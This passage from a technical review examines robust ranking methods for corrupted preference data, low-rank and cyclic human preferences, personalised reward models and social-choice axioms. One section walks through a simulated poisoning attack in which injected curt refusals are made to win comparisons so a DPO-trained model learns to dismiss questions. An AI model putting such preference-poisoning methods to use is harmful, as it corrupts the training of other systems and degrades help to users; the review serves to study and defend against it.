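Even with thousands of responses, the repair adds little within the theorem's limit on the adversary. With as many comparisons as Theorem 1 requires, the honest pairs would almost certainly all point the right way, so if at most one entry in 1,024 is false in each row, at most about 0.1% of all pairs point the wrong way. Nguyen and colleagues cite an inequality by which a Copeland ranking disagrees with the truth on at most 1 + γ = 6 times as many pairs as the corrupted matrix does. Ranking the unrepaired data this way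 would therefore misorder at most about 0.6% of pairs. So for any ε above 0.006, plain Copeland achieves what the theorem guarantees for RORATRON. Nguyen and colleagues use the same inequality to argue that an unprotected ranking can be very poor, but their example reverses every pair, which their limit on the adversary rules out.

### Three trillion comparisons per pair

The first version of the bound on K is easy to evaluate for fifteen evenly spaced scores between 0 and 1, with μ = 1, γ = 5 and ε = 0.1. This value of ε allows ten wrong pairs out of 105.

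- Neighbouring scores differ by 1/14, so Δ is 0.0714 and Δ² is 0.0051.
- The worst response beats the best 26.9% of the time. The logit's steepness at half that probability is 1/(0.134 × 0.866), so L is 8.6 and L² is 73.8.
- The terms in n give log²15 × (10 log 15 + 2 log 2) = 7.33 × 28.5 ≈ 209.

Together:

K ≥ 16384 × 6 × 73.8 × 209 / (0.1 × 0.0051) ≈ 3 × 10¹²

Comparing all 105 pairs that often would take nearly 40,000 judgements from every person alive. Using the true μ² of 1.81 raises the requirement to about 10 trillion comparisons per pair. The second version of the bound gives 23 trillion with μ = 1, as does the single bound in Nguyen and colleagues' earlier workshop version of the paper. Theorem 2, which covers data with missing pairs, requires about 709,000 comparisons of each observed pair, multiplied by an unspecified constant.

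Algorithms often need far less data than their proofs require, because constants like 16384 come from the method of proof. This is clearly true of the number of comparisons. The proof requires the spectral norm of the sampling noise to be smaller than 0.00007, a thousandth of the gap between neighbouring scores. A rough calculation with the normal distribution suggests that, with honest data, counting wins would reach an average ranking distance of 0.1 after about 16 comparisons per pair. Reaching the theorem's much higher confidence might take several times as many. Honest data are the right comparison because the theorem allows no corruption at this size.

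It is harder to tell how loose the corruption limit is. By the cut-majority theorem, a coordinated attacker who can falsify four of each response's 14 pairs can produce a tie that no method can break. The true limit for RORATRON at n = 15 is therefore between zero and three pairs per response. Simulations could narrow this range if the attacker chose which pairs to falsify, the data came from a realistic number of comparisons, and the corruption increased until the method failed.

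### Ten comparisons per pair

With realistic amounts of data, the logit matrix is a problem even without an attacker, because any pair on which annotators are unanimous has an infinite logit. Suppose honest annotators compare each pair of the same fifteen responses five times. On average, about ten of the 105 pairs will be unanimous. With ten comparisons per pair, the expected number is still about one. These responses have unusually close scores, and wider gaps make unanimity more likely. If annotators prefer one response to another 90% of the time, ten comparisons will be unanimous 35% of the time.

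Capping the win share at 99% turns an infinite logit into 4.6. Another common fix adds half a win to each side, so ten wins out of ten become 10.5 out of 11, with a logit of 3.0. The largest true logit in this example is 1, so with either fix an uncorrupted result looks like a large outlier, and robust PCA may treat it as corruption.

Checking the matrix rank doesn't help with this little data either, because chance variation nearly always raises it from 2 to 14, the maximum for a table of this kind with fifteen items. The strength of each component, measured by its singular value, also fails to separate real preferences from chance. The two true components both have a strength of 4.6, but with ten comparisons per pair, noise alone produces components with strengths between 4 and 5. Reducing the noise to a tenth of the true strength would take about a thousand comparisons per pair.

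### The synthetic test with 500 items

In their largest simulation, Nguyen and colleagues drew 500 Bradley–Terry scores from a normal distribution and computed the true logits. They corrupted each entry with probability d/n by randomly adding or subtracting a number between 5 and 10. They varied d and the spread of the scores, averaged five runs per setting, and compared RORATRON with maximum likelihood, Rank Centrality and the Borda count. RORATRON beat the other three methods in every case, and its error stayed low as the problem got harder.

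At d = 100, a fifth of the entries were false, at least 200 times as many as the theorem allows. The method can therefore work far beyond its guarantee, but the experiment shows this only for conspicuous errors in random places. When the scores have a standard deviation of 2, only about 8% of true logits have a magnitude of 5 or more, while every false entry is off by at least 5. An error of 5 turns an even contest into a 99.3% preference, a win share that ten comparisons can't produce. An attacker who wanted to escape notice would choose smaller changes that agreed with one another. Nguyen and colleagues don't report how many comparisons per pair they simulated, and they describe adding the corruption to the true logits, so it is unclear how much sampling noise the test contained.

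### Fifteen responses to one prompt

The next test used a prompt from MT-Bench, a set of 80 test questions for chatbots, which asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii. Nguyen and colleagues collected fifteen responses from different models and had GPT-4 Turbo rate them all at once on a scale from 0 to 1. It gave the best response 0.95 and the worst 0.20, with every other rating a multiple of 0.05 in between and no ties. They used these ratings as Bradley–Terry scores and computed the preference matrix from them. (Taken literally, their sign-reversed formula would turn the ratings upside down, but that is probably just a slip in notation.)

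The test used a Bradley–Terry matrix constructed to have rank 2, so it can show whether the algorithm recovers such a matrix but not whether human preferences form one. It also used exact probabilities instead of estimates from comparisons. In the matrix, the second-best response beats the third-best 51.25% of the time, and reliably distinguishing that from a tie would take more than 6,000 direct comparisons of the two responses.

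Nguyen and colleagues then deleted 10% of the pairs at random and corrupted 10%, and CURATRON reconstructed the original matrix almost perfectly. They also varied both percentages, again with five runs per setting. They measured the error as the square root of the summed squared differences between the recovered and true matrices, divided by the square root of the true matrix's summed squared entries.

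| | Workshop version | Later version | Later version with dummy responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs needed for exact recovery without corruption | 50–55% | 60% | 30% |
| Error with no missing pairs | about 6% at 35% corruption | 0% at 10% corruption | 0% at 40% corruption |
| Error with missing and corrupted pairs | about 4% at 15% of each | about 1% at 10% of each | about 2% at 20% of each |

The first two columns aren't directly comparable, because the two versions of the paper corrupted the data differently. In the workshop version, Nguyen and colleagues added a random number between −5 and 5 to a probability. Nine times out of ten the result is below 0 or above 1, where the logit is undefined, and they don't explain how they handled this. In the later version, they drew the false values from the range 26.9% to 73.1%, which honest preferences can take when all scores lie between 0 and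 1.

An error of a few per cent is also less impressive than it sounds, because all the true probabilities are fairly close to one half. A matrix with one half in every entry, which amounts to treating every pair as a tie, has an error of only about 15% for the Hawaii ratings and about 20% for scores spread over the whole range from 0 to 1.

With no corruption, CURATRON needs more data than a simple Bradley–Terry fit. When the probabilities are exact, 14 pairs that link all fifteen responses are enough to recover the whole matrix, because logits can be added along any chain of compared pairs. CURATRON's completion step needed about 63 pairs. Nguyen and colleagues didn't compare it with any other method in this test, so their results don't show this difference.

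### Why dummy responses help

To improve recovery, Nguyen and colleagues added 15 dummy responses to the table to represent blank or nonsensical answers. Without collecting any comparisons for the dummies, they entered a probability of 73.1% that each real response would beat each dummy, and 50% that one dummy would beat another. With the dummies added, the algorithm recovered the matrix exactly even when 40% of the comparisons were false.

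The improvement comes from the algebra. A 73.1% preference has a logit of 1, so each dummy adds a column with a 1 next to every real response. This constant column is half of the answer, and robust PCA does not otherwise use it. The larger table still has rank 2, but it no longer fits the Bradley–Terry model, because no dummy can score exactly one point below both the best response and the worst.

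So adding the dummies is sensible and has little downside if the Bradley–Terry model is right. If the true matrix belongs to the wider low-rank class but doesn't fit Bradley–Terry, adding them raises its matrix rank from 2 to 4, and an algorithm limited to rank 2 will distort honest preferences. Developers who use dummies therefore lose the generality that Theorem 1 offers.

Exact recovery with 40% corruption is consistent with the worst-case limit of about a quarter because the false values were random and didn't support any common alternative, while the remaining 60% agreed perfectly. Real comparisons would not agree perfectly even if every annotator were honest.

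### The training test

In the last experiment, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the repair protects a language model during training. They took 34 models' answers to all 80 MT-Bench prompts, which GPT-4 had rated from 1 to 10, and computed a preference matrix for each prompt. They argued that GPT-4's ratings could substitute for human comparisons because GPT-4 had been trained extensively on human preferences.

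Nguyen and colleagues then simulated an attack by injecting five curt refusals for each prompt, such as "That's not my responsibility, nor is it something I'm willing to help with." They assumed the data collection system would first give new responses an average score. The attacker made each refusal win 70–73% of its comparisons against a random 45% of the real responses, and made some of the best responses look barely better than weaker ones. These manipulations moved the refusals to the top of the rankings. To repair the matrices, the researchers applied RORATRON with dummy responses.

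For each version of the data, the experiment paired the top three responses to each prompt with 21 of the lowest-ranked, giving 1,680 comparisons, or about 26 training updates. It then used DPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on each version and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, where one GPT-4 Turbo model compares the trained model's answers with those of another GPT-4 Turbo model.

| Training data | Length-corrected win rate | Standard error | Average answer length |
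|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.20% | 0.44 | 1,725 |
| Corrupted | 0.00% | 0.00 | 170 |
| Recovered | 10.84% | 0.53 | 1,718 |

The attack caused the model trained on corrupted data to dismiss most questions, with replies such as "I don't have the patience for this right now." Training on the recovered data prevented this, which is the best evidence that the method can be useful in practice. But the clean matrices had a rank of exactly 2, so any tampering that raised the rank was easy to detect.

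The model trained on the recovered data scored 2.6 points higher than the one trained on the original data. Recovery alone can't explain this, because perfect recovery should roughly match the original result, and Nguyen and colleagues expected no significant gains from such a small dataset. The difference is nearly four standard errors, so the choice of test questions is unlikely to explain it. However, they trained only one model on each dataset, and the standard errors don't include variation between training runs or in the random pairing of responses.

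Training against the refusals may also have made the model more helpful. If the repair removed the attacker's changes perfectly, the refusals would return to their assumed average score, near the middle of the ranking. Some would then probably be among the 21 low-ranked responses. Even then, the algorithm couldn't learn to rank refusals last, as a person would, because no honest comparison in the data shows that preference.

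The test also lacks a simple baseline. The five refusals that Nguyen and colleagues list are each at most about 20 words long, and if these were the only ones, each appeared under all 80 prompts. A filter for very short answers or repeated text would have caught them without any matrix methods. Nguyen and colleagues also didn't report the model's score before DPO, so it is unclear whether training on even the original data improved it.

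No independent replication of these experiments seems to have been published. A stronger test of RORATRON would use repeated human judgements, subtler injected responses and several training runs for each method. It would also compare methods under a common protocol, as the benchmark described in *Clean First, Align Later* does for 13 methods of cleaning preference data. (The section "Does robust treatment of preference data produce better-aligned models?" covers other robust training methods.)

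## Are human preferences low-rank?

Researchers use "low-rank" for two different claims about preferences. Nguyen and colleagues apply the term to the logit matrix, which pools everyone's answers to compare pairs of items. Researchers working on personalised models apply it to a table of scores with one row per annotator and one column per item. If this table has low matrix rank, people differ from one another along only a few dimensions, such as how much they value brevity or caution.

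The same people can satisfy one claim and violate the other:

| | Logit matrix | Annotator table |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | items by items | annotators by items |
| Entry | log-odds that annotators as a group prefer one item to another | score that one annotator gives one item |
| Matrix rank if everyone has the same scores | 2 | 1 |
| Matrix rank for the two honest groups described below | 4 | 2 |

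No one seems to have tested either claim directly on human judgements of chatbot responses. The indirect evidence suggests that a single set of scores is too simple, but it doesn't show how many dimensions would be enough.

### A cycle can have matrix rank 2

A cycle among three responses passes Nguyen and colleagues' check for clean data, which looks for a matrix rank near 2. Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. The logit of 70% is 0.85, so the logit matrix is

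| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.85 | −0.85 |
| B | −0.85 | 0 | 0.85 |
| C | 0.85 | −0.85 | 0 |

The three rows add up to zero, so any two of them determine the third.

Much larger cycles can also be low-rank. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes a cycle in which the responses are evenly spaced around a circle and the logit for each pair is the sine of the angle between them. The logit matrix has rank 2 for any number of responses. With five responses, each one beats the next 72% of the time and the one after that 64% of the time, and loses to the other two. All five have the same Copeland score, and every ranking gets at least three of the ten pairs wrong.

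A little geometry explains this. Any logit matrix with a matrix rank of 2 gives each item a point (a_i, b_i) in a plane, with

logit(P_ij) = a_i b_j − b_i a_j

The Bradley–Terry model is the case where every b_i is 1, so all the points lie on one line and a_i is the score. There are cycles if the points surround the origin, but none if they all lie on one side of some line through the origin. The matrix rank is the same in both cases, so a developer has to check for cycles separately.

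Cycles can arise even when every individual is consistent. If a third of annotators rank the responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then one two-thirds majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C and another prefers C to A. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) traces this observation to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century writings on church elections. But disagreement between consistent people can't produce the 70% cycle. Each of them agrees with at most two of its three preferences, so the three percentages can't add up to more than 200, and here they add up to 210. If the same population judged every pair, at least 10% of people would have to give cyclic answers themselves.

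### Honest groups can have matrix rank 4

The check can also fail in the other direction. Suppose 60% of annotators give responses A, B, C and D scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, while the other 40% give them 0, 3, 1 and 2. Each group follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and nobody lies. A developer who pools the answers sees the weighted average of the two groups' probabilities:

| Preference | Larger group | Smaller group | Pooled | Pooled logit (ψ) |
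|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 73.1% | 4.7% | 45.8% | −0.17 |
| A over C | 88.1% | 26.9% | 63.6% | 0.56 |
| A over D | 95.3% | 11.9% | 61.9% | 0.49 |
| B over C | 73.1% | 88.1% | 79.1% | 1.33 |
| B over D | 88.1% | 73.1% | 82.1% | 1.52 |
| C over D | 73.1% | 26.9% | 54.6% | 0.19 |

With four items numbered 1 to 4, the logit matrix has a matrix rank of at most 2 exactly when

ψ₁₂ψ₃₄ − ψ₁₃ψ₂₄ + ψ₁₄ψ₂₃ = 0

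Here the three terms add up to −0.03 − 0.85 + 0.65 ≈ −0.23, so the matrix has rank 4. A check that treats high matrix rank as tampering would flag this disagreement. Loop checking has the same problem. The logits from A to B to C and back to A add up to 0.60 instead of zero, so with enough data Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm would look for a false pair in that loop.

The pooled preferences contain no cycle and rank the responses B, A, C, D. Singh and Davidov (2024), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, split preferences into a linear part, which fits a set of scores, and a cyclic part. They point out that preferences can have a cyclic part and still be transitive.

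In this example, the matrix departs only slightly from rank 2. Its main component has a strength of 2.17, and the extra one only 0.11. A rough calculation suggests that each pair would need about 1,550 comparisons before the −0.23 was two standard errors from zero. The check therefore could not reliably detect these groups with ten comparisons per pair, but it would with several thousand.

The departure from rank 2 is small because averaging probabilities is nearly the same as averaging scores when preferences are mild. If both groups' scores were closer together, the pooled matrix would be even closer to rank 2. The departure is largest when groups have strong, opposed preferences.

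Repairing such data could change the ranking. Robust PCA, which looks for a few false entries, has no way to know that the extra component comes from a second group. With four responses, altering any one of the six pairs can restore matrix rank 2. One such alteration raises the logit for A against B from −0.17 to 1.09, which moves A into first place. The smallest alteration, to A against C, leaves the order alone. (The section "What does a single ranking mean when people want different things?" asks which group's ranking should win.)

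Users of RORATRON could set r to 4 to allow for disagreement, but this weakens the protection against tampering. For fifteen responses, a rank-2 logit matrix is determined by 27 numbers and a rank-4 matrix by 50, out of a possible 105. The higher rank leaves less redundancy for detecting a false pair, and it halves the corruption limit in Theorem 1 for the same μ. Rank 4 may still be too low, because an average of Bradley–Terry probabilities doesn't generally follow any low-rank formula exactly.

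### How often judgements form cycles

Most published cycle rates come from language models acting as judges. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) studied long answers to open-ended questions and found rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reported 10.8% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

A judge who tossed coins would produce cycles in 25% of triples, and even a judge who followed the Bradley–Terry model perfectly would produce some by chance. If three responses have scores spaced one point apart, single judgements of the three pairs form a cycle 12.7% of the time. A cycle rate of 10% or 15% is compatible with a single set of scores and random noise, although noise is a less plausible explanation if the judge gives nearly the same answer every time.

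Some cycles also come from how the question is presented, because many models favour whichever response appears in a particular position. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found that more capable models had fewer cycles on questions from Quora, with a correlation of −0.67 across 20 models. Leaving out the six models with strong position bias weakened the correlation to −0.60.

Chawla and colleagues tested whether noise could explain the inconsistencies. They asked seven openly available models to compare every pair among 50 items on each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which city is larger, which isotope has the longer half-life, and which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice. They used four versions of each prompt, showed the items in both orders, and repeated every question.

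If choices come from one set of scores plus the same kind of random noise for every item, they satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. This means that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. Chawla and colleagues measured how far models fell short of this, then simulated how large the shortfall would be if each win rate depended only on the difference in overall popularity between the two items. The models' shortfall was larger than the simulated one on nearly every task, even with the prompt and order held fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete.

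This is good evidence against the Bradley–Terry model for these judges, but it doesn't rule out a low-rank logit matrix. Suppose that, in the wider low-rank class, A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0 and weights of 1, 1 and 0.2. A beats B 73% of the time, B beats C 55% and A beats C only 60%. These rates violate strong stochastic transitivity, but the logit matrix has rank 2 and the order is still A, B, C.

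Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) offer another argument against the Bradley–Terry model in *Can LLMs Rank?*, but their result would be expected under any model. They had three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters decide who should get priority for housing or emergency care. The share of cyclic triples stayed roughly constant as the number of people being ranked grew, whereas in a Bradley–Terry model with evenly spaced scores it falls towards zero. But they varied the number of people by taking random subsets of one set of comparisons. A random triple from a random subset is a random triple from the whole set, so the expected share of cycles doesn't depend on the subset's size. The share falls in the evenly spaced model because each added item widens the range of scores.

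Nobody seems to have published a comparable cycle rate for people judging chatbot responses. Rates for language models are a poor substitute, because some of their cycles come from inconsistent knowledge of facts. On the city task, DeepSeek-R1 14B behaved as if Denver, which ranks nineteenth by population, were sometimes third and sometimes forty-first.

### One group or several?

Chawla and colleagues argue that a mixture of consistent orderings explains such inconsistencies better than one noisy ordering. For each comparison, their model picks one of up to five sets of Bradley–Terry scores at random and follows it, though sometimes it chooses by coin toss instead. In most cases, it predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single set of scores.

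They also fitted the model to human answers to the car dilemmas, taken from the Moral Machine experiment, an online survey. The answers split into three components:

- The largest, with 59% of comparisons, protected children and pregnant women and sacrificed executives and criminals.
- Another 26% did roughly the reverse, saving law-abiding, high-status people such as doctors and executives.
- The remaining 15% had almost no correlation with the ranking of Gemma 4 31B, the model that matched the largest component.

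Mixing groups this different would normally raise the matrix rank of pooled human judgements, so this is the closest thing to evidence that the rank is above 2, but it is indirect. The model assigns a component to each comparison, not to each person, so the 59% may not correspond to 59% of people. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't distinguish a mixture from noise correlated across comparisons. Moral dilemmas about strangers' lives probably divide people more sharply than a choice between two drafts of an email does.

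### Models that allow cycles

If cycles are real, a reward model that gives each response one score can't represent them. The general preference model, proposed in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024), instead gives each response a point in one or more planes. It computes the same expression as above, a_i b_j − b_i a_j, in each plane, and the preference between two responses depends on the sum across planes. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this model in reinforcement learning and explains that a small learned component also sets how much each plane counts for a given prompt.

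A logit matrix always has an even matrix rank, because each entry is the negative of its mirror image. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* shows that a matrix rank of 2d is equivalent to a sum of d planes. One plane can represent a cycle, but not also a response that beats every member of the cycle. That response would need all the members on one side of a line through the origin, and they have to surround the origin to form a cycle. Representing both takes a second plane, so the matrix rank is already 4 when three mediocre answers form a cycle and a fourth is clearly better than all of them.

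*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* tested the model on artificial cycles. It took existing ratings of responses for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following, and looked for triples in which A beat B on one criterion, B beat C on another and C beat A on a third. This gave four datasets of 216 to 363 examples. The test can show that the model learns cycles when they exist, but not that annotators produce them. A person might switch criteria like this from pair to pair, or might weigh all the criteria every time and produce no cycles.

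### When people differ along a few dimensions

The claim about the annotator table has an older history in recommendation systems. Write X_ij for the score that annotator i gives item j. Each annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model with personal scores, so the probability that i prefers item j to item k is σ(X_ij − X_ik). If X has a matrix rank of r, it is the product of two smaller tables:

X_ij = u_i1 v_j1 + u_i2 v_j2 + … + u_ir v_jr

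The v values describe the item's features, such as how long or how cautious it is, and the u values measure how much the annotator cares about each feature. In the earlier example, each annotator's scores are either (3, 2, 1, 0) or (0, 3, 1, 2), so the annotator table has matrix rank 2, even though the pooled logit matrix has matrix rank 4. *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (Negahban, Oh and colleagues, 2017) points out that if annotators fall into r groups, and everyone in a group has the same scores, the matrix rank is at most r.

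With N annotators and M items, the two smaller tables contain r(N + M) numbers, or r(1 + M/N) per annotator. Park, Zhang and colleagues proved in *Preference Completion* (2015) that this is also roughly the minimum number of comparisons each person must make under any algorithm, up to constants and logarithmic factors. Their own algorithm needs only slightly more, provided that no one sees a particular item too often. With five dimensions and as many annotators as items, the formula gives ten comparisons per person, whether there are a hundred items or a hundred thousand, though the omitted logarithmic factor can be large in practice. If each person were studied in isolation, the number of comparisons they needed to make would grow with the number of items.

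The theory of Negahban, Oh and colleagues also covers restrictions on which items people can compare. In their example, a shop sells cars and watches. Nobody compares a car with a watch, but a customer's taste in cars can help predict their taste in watches. Chatbot data have the same structure, with prompts in place of product categories. If the annotator table has low rank, a person's judgments on one prompt can help predict their judgments on another. The separate comparison graphs for those prompts can't provide this link.

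### Personalised reward models

A language model can produce far too many responses to give each one its own column. Several groups therefore replaced the item features with a neural network that computes them from the prompt and response. The reward for annotator i is then

r_i(x, y) = u_i1 φ_1(x, y) + … + u_id φ_d(x, y)

where everyone shares the d functions φ and each person has their own weights u. A new user only has to answer enough questions to set d weights. In spring 2025, three teams published this design under different names: LoRe, PReF (personalization via reward factorization) and reward-feature models. PAL, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2024, instead places each person at an ideal point, a blend of a few prototypes, and in its main version scores responses by their distance from that point.

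| Method | Dimensions | Judgements | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe | chosen between 2 and 50 by validation | general prompts (PersonalLLM) | 2,000 simulated |
| | | summaries of Reddit posts | 40 real |
| | | conversations (PRISM) | 1,286 real |
| PReF | little gain beyond 6 | PRISM prompts | simulated by language models |
| | | general prompts | 84 simulated, then 28 real volunteers |
| Reward features | 32 or more worked best | UltraFeedback | simulated from 13 features |
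| PAL, as tested against LoRe | chosen between 2 and 50 by validation | same as LoRe | same as LoRe |

The simulated tests provide little evidence about people, because most of them used data constructed to have low matrix rank. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) created each simulated user as a weighted mix of ten existing reward models, so the annotator table couldn't have a matrix rank above 10. Its method predicted the choices of the most varied users 93.8% of the time, compared with 86.4% for a single reward model.

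With real people, the gains were smaller or harder to interpret. The Reddit data came from 40 paid workers who had each made at least 50 judgements. After training on 150 comparisons from each of 20 workers, LoRe predicted preferences correctly 66.5% of the time, compared with 63.7% for a single reward model and 64.1% for PAL. On PRISM, which has participants from 75 countries, LoRe reached 71.0%, against 62.5% for a single model and 64.9% for PAL.

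The PRISM result is surprisingly good because each person contributed fewer than four training comparisons on average, which is very little data for fitting even a handful of personal weights. LoRe was still as accurate for new people as for those in the training data. Bose and colleagues could have checked how much of the gain came from personalization by giving people each other's weights. They also don't report how many dimensions they selected by validation, so their results show that several dimensions can work better than one, but not how many are needed.

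With an accuracy of about two thirds, the model may also be missing dimensions. Some of the errors are unavoidable, since people contradict themselves. Distinguishing inconsistency from tastes that the model can't express would require repeated judgements from the same workers.

In their paper on PReF, *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) came closest to measuring the annotator table's matrix rank. On PRISM, accuracy improved little beyond six dimensions, and the strengths of the table's components levelled off at about the same point. But PRISM's participants didn't judge the same responses, so the researchers used language models to simulate the users and supply 50 judgements per prompt. The six dimensions therefore describe differences between simulated users, which may be simpler than those between real people. The researchers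 also gave PReF only 40 answers per user, and more dimensions are harder to estimate from a fixed number of answers.

PReF was then tested on 28 volunteers, with dimensions learned from simulated users. Each volunteer answered 15 questions to set their weights, then chose between ordinary GPT-4o answers and personalised versions on 15 more. They preferred the personalised version 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. This is encouraging, but there was no comparison with answers personalised for someone else, so some of the benefit may come from changes nearly everyone likes.

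The number of dimensions that works best isn't a reliable estimate of the true number either. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) simulated people who liked or disliked each of 13 features, such as a response's length or its number of adverbs. Thirteen dimensions could describe these people perfectly, but the method did best with 32 or more, presumably because it had to learn the features and learned them imperfectly. The paper's other main test used eight or ten reward models in place of simulated people. Those models had learned from real human judgements, but each represents an average over many annotators, so much of the individual variation was probably already lost.

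Barreto and colleagues also proved a bound on how well such a model generalises to new people. With a fixed number of annotators, the bound never falls to zero, however many comparisons each one makes. For a fixed total number of comparisons, it is lowest when each comparison comes from a different randomly chosen person. This conflicts with estimating annotator reliability, which works best with many labels from each person.

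More recent work tries to make the dimensions readable. *From Weights to Words* (2026) has language models compare responses along named dimensions, then learns each person's preferences over that small set. A developer could then see that a user seems to value brevity, for example, and correct the model if that is wrong. Restricting preferences to a few named dimensions makes them easier to learn, but it assumes that preferences are low-rank instead of testing whether they are.

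### What a direct test would need

To test whether the annotator table is low-rank, researchers need the same people to judge many of the same pairs. They could then hide some of the answers and count how many dimensions it takes to predict them as accurately as people's own consistency allows. Shenfeld and colleagues note that most datasets lack this overlap. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected unusually many human ratings for each pair of responses to open-ended questions, because existing datasets typically had about three annotators per item. Its data are a promising candidate for this test if enough of the annotators rated many of the same pairs.

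Testing the logit matrix requires a different design, with at least four responses to each prompt and judgements of every pair. With only one prompt, dozens of annotators per pair would be far too few to detect the two groups in the earlier example, but combining many prompts could reveal a consistent departure from matrix rank 2. Researchers would also need to record which annotator made each judgement. If the extra components disappeared within groups of like-minded annotators, disagreement between the groups would be the likely cause. If they remained, researchers would have more reason to look for tampering.

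## What does a single ranking mean when people want different things?

Even if researchers could show that the extra structure in a preference matrix came from honest groups with different tastes, a developer who needs one ranking would still have to decide how to combine the groups' preferences. That decision can determine which option ranks first, even when no judgement is mistaken.

Suppose 55% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, the other 45% rank them B, C, A, and everyone compares pairs according to their ranking. Then A beats B in 55% of comparisons and C in 55%, and B always beats C.

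| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority contests won | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Borda count (sum of win shares) | 1.10 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
| Bradley–Terry score, with C set to 0 | 0.99 | 1.52 | 0 |

Option A wins every majority contest, but option B has the highest Borda count. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to evenly sampled pairs also ranks B first. It predicts that B beats A 63% of the time, but the true figure is 45%.

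RORATRON sorts by Copeland score, so it puts A first if the repair doesn't change these preferences, while an ordinary reward model would favour B. Nguyen and colleagues chose the Copeland score because it comes with a bound on ranking errors, but that bound is unrelated to whose preferences should count.

Which response should win depends on how strongly people feel, and their rankings don't show that. If 55% of people rank A above B and the other 45% rank B above A, either response could have the higher average satisfaction. Suppose satisfaction runs from 0 to 1 and everyone values their preferred response at 1. If the 55% value B at 0.9 and the 45% value A at 0, then B averages 0.95 and A averages 0.55. If the 55% instead value B at 0.1 and the 45% value A at 0.9, then A averages 0.96 and B averages 0.51.

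### Preference learning follows the Borda count

B's win in the Bradley–Terry fit is an instance of a general rule that Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). Standard preference learning orders responses exactly by Borda count when there is "hidden context", which is anything that affects a judgement but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model flexible enough to give each response any score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) traces the link between Bradley–Terry scores and the Borda count back to Zermelo, but the early proofs assumed that preferences followed the Bradley–Terry model, which the 2023 theorem does not.

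In effect, the Borda count replaces each person's satisfaction with a percentile, the share of the other responses that this person likes less. A response can therefore gain or lose because of other responses that nobody would choose. In the example, every annotator thinks C is worse than B, but B wins only because C is included. Without C, A beats B by 55 to 45.

The winner also depends on how often annotators compare each pair. If they compare B with C less than an eighth as often as they compare each of the other pairs, the Bradley–Terry fit puts A first. A developer can therefore unintentionally change the winner through the sampling plan, even if no annotator's preferences change.

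Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that the Borda order matches the order of average satisfaction if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. This condition is plausible for random noise, but not when a minority cares intensely about one response. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most of the customers are well off and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave it out, which helps most users a little and greatly harms the students who need the money.

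A theorem shows that if people always choose the response they like more, no deterministic learning method can correctly rank responses by average satisfaction for every population, even with unlimited comparisons.

### Axioms that preference learning breaks

Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences, judges a rule by the conditions it meets, called axioms. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) starts from Arrow's impossibility theorem, which concerns rules for ranking three or more items. Suppose a rule meets four conditions:

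- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a complete ranking with no cycles.
- Its order for two items depends only on how people order those two.
- It puts one item above another whenever everyone does.

Arrow proved that any such rule copies one person's ranking. The Borda count violates the third condition, as C's influence on the ranking of A and B shows. Majority voting violates the second, because majorities can form a Condorcet cycle. Ranked Pairs resolves cycles by discarding the majority with the smallest margin, but whether it discards the result between A and B can depend on the margins in other contests, so it also violates the third condition.

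*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tests reward learning against two axioms. The first, Pareto optimality, is the fourth condition above. The second, pairwise majority consistency, requires the rule to return the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and the reward model can represent it. Preference learning violates the second axiom in the 55/45 example, where the majority ranking is A, B, C but the learned ranking is B, A, C.

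Preference learning with a restricted reward model can fail to reproduce even a judgement that all annotators share. Ge and colleagues studied rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features. They proved that fitting such a reward with any loss in a broad convex class, which includes the Bradley–Terry loss, violates both axioms for some sets of responses and annotators. This holds even when every annotator supplies a complete ranking that a weighted sum of those features could produce.

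Their construction becomes intuitive if we call the two features length and accuracy, measured relative to response 5:

| Response | Length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | −0.1 | 0.05 |

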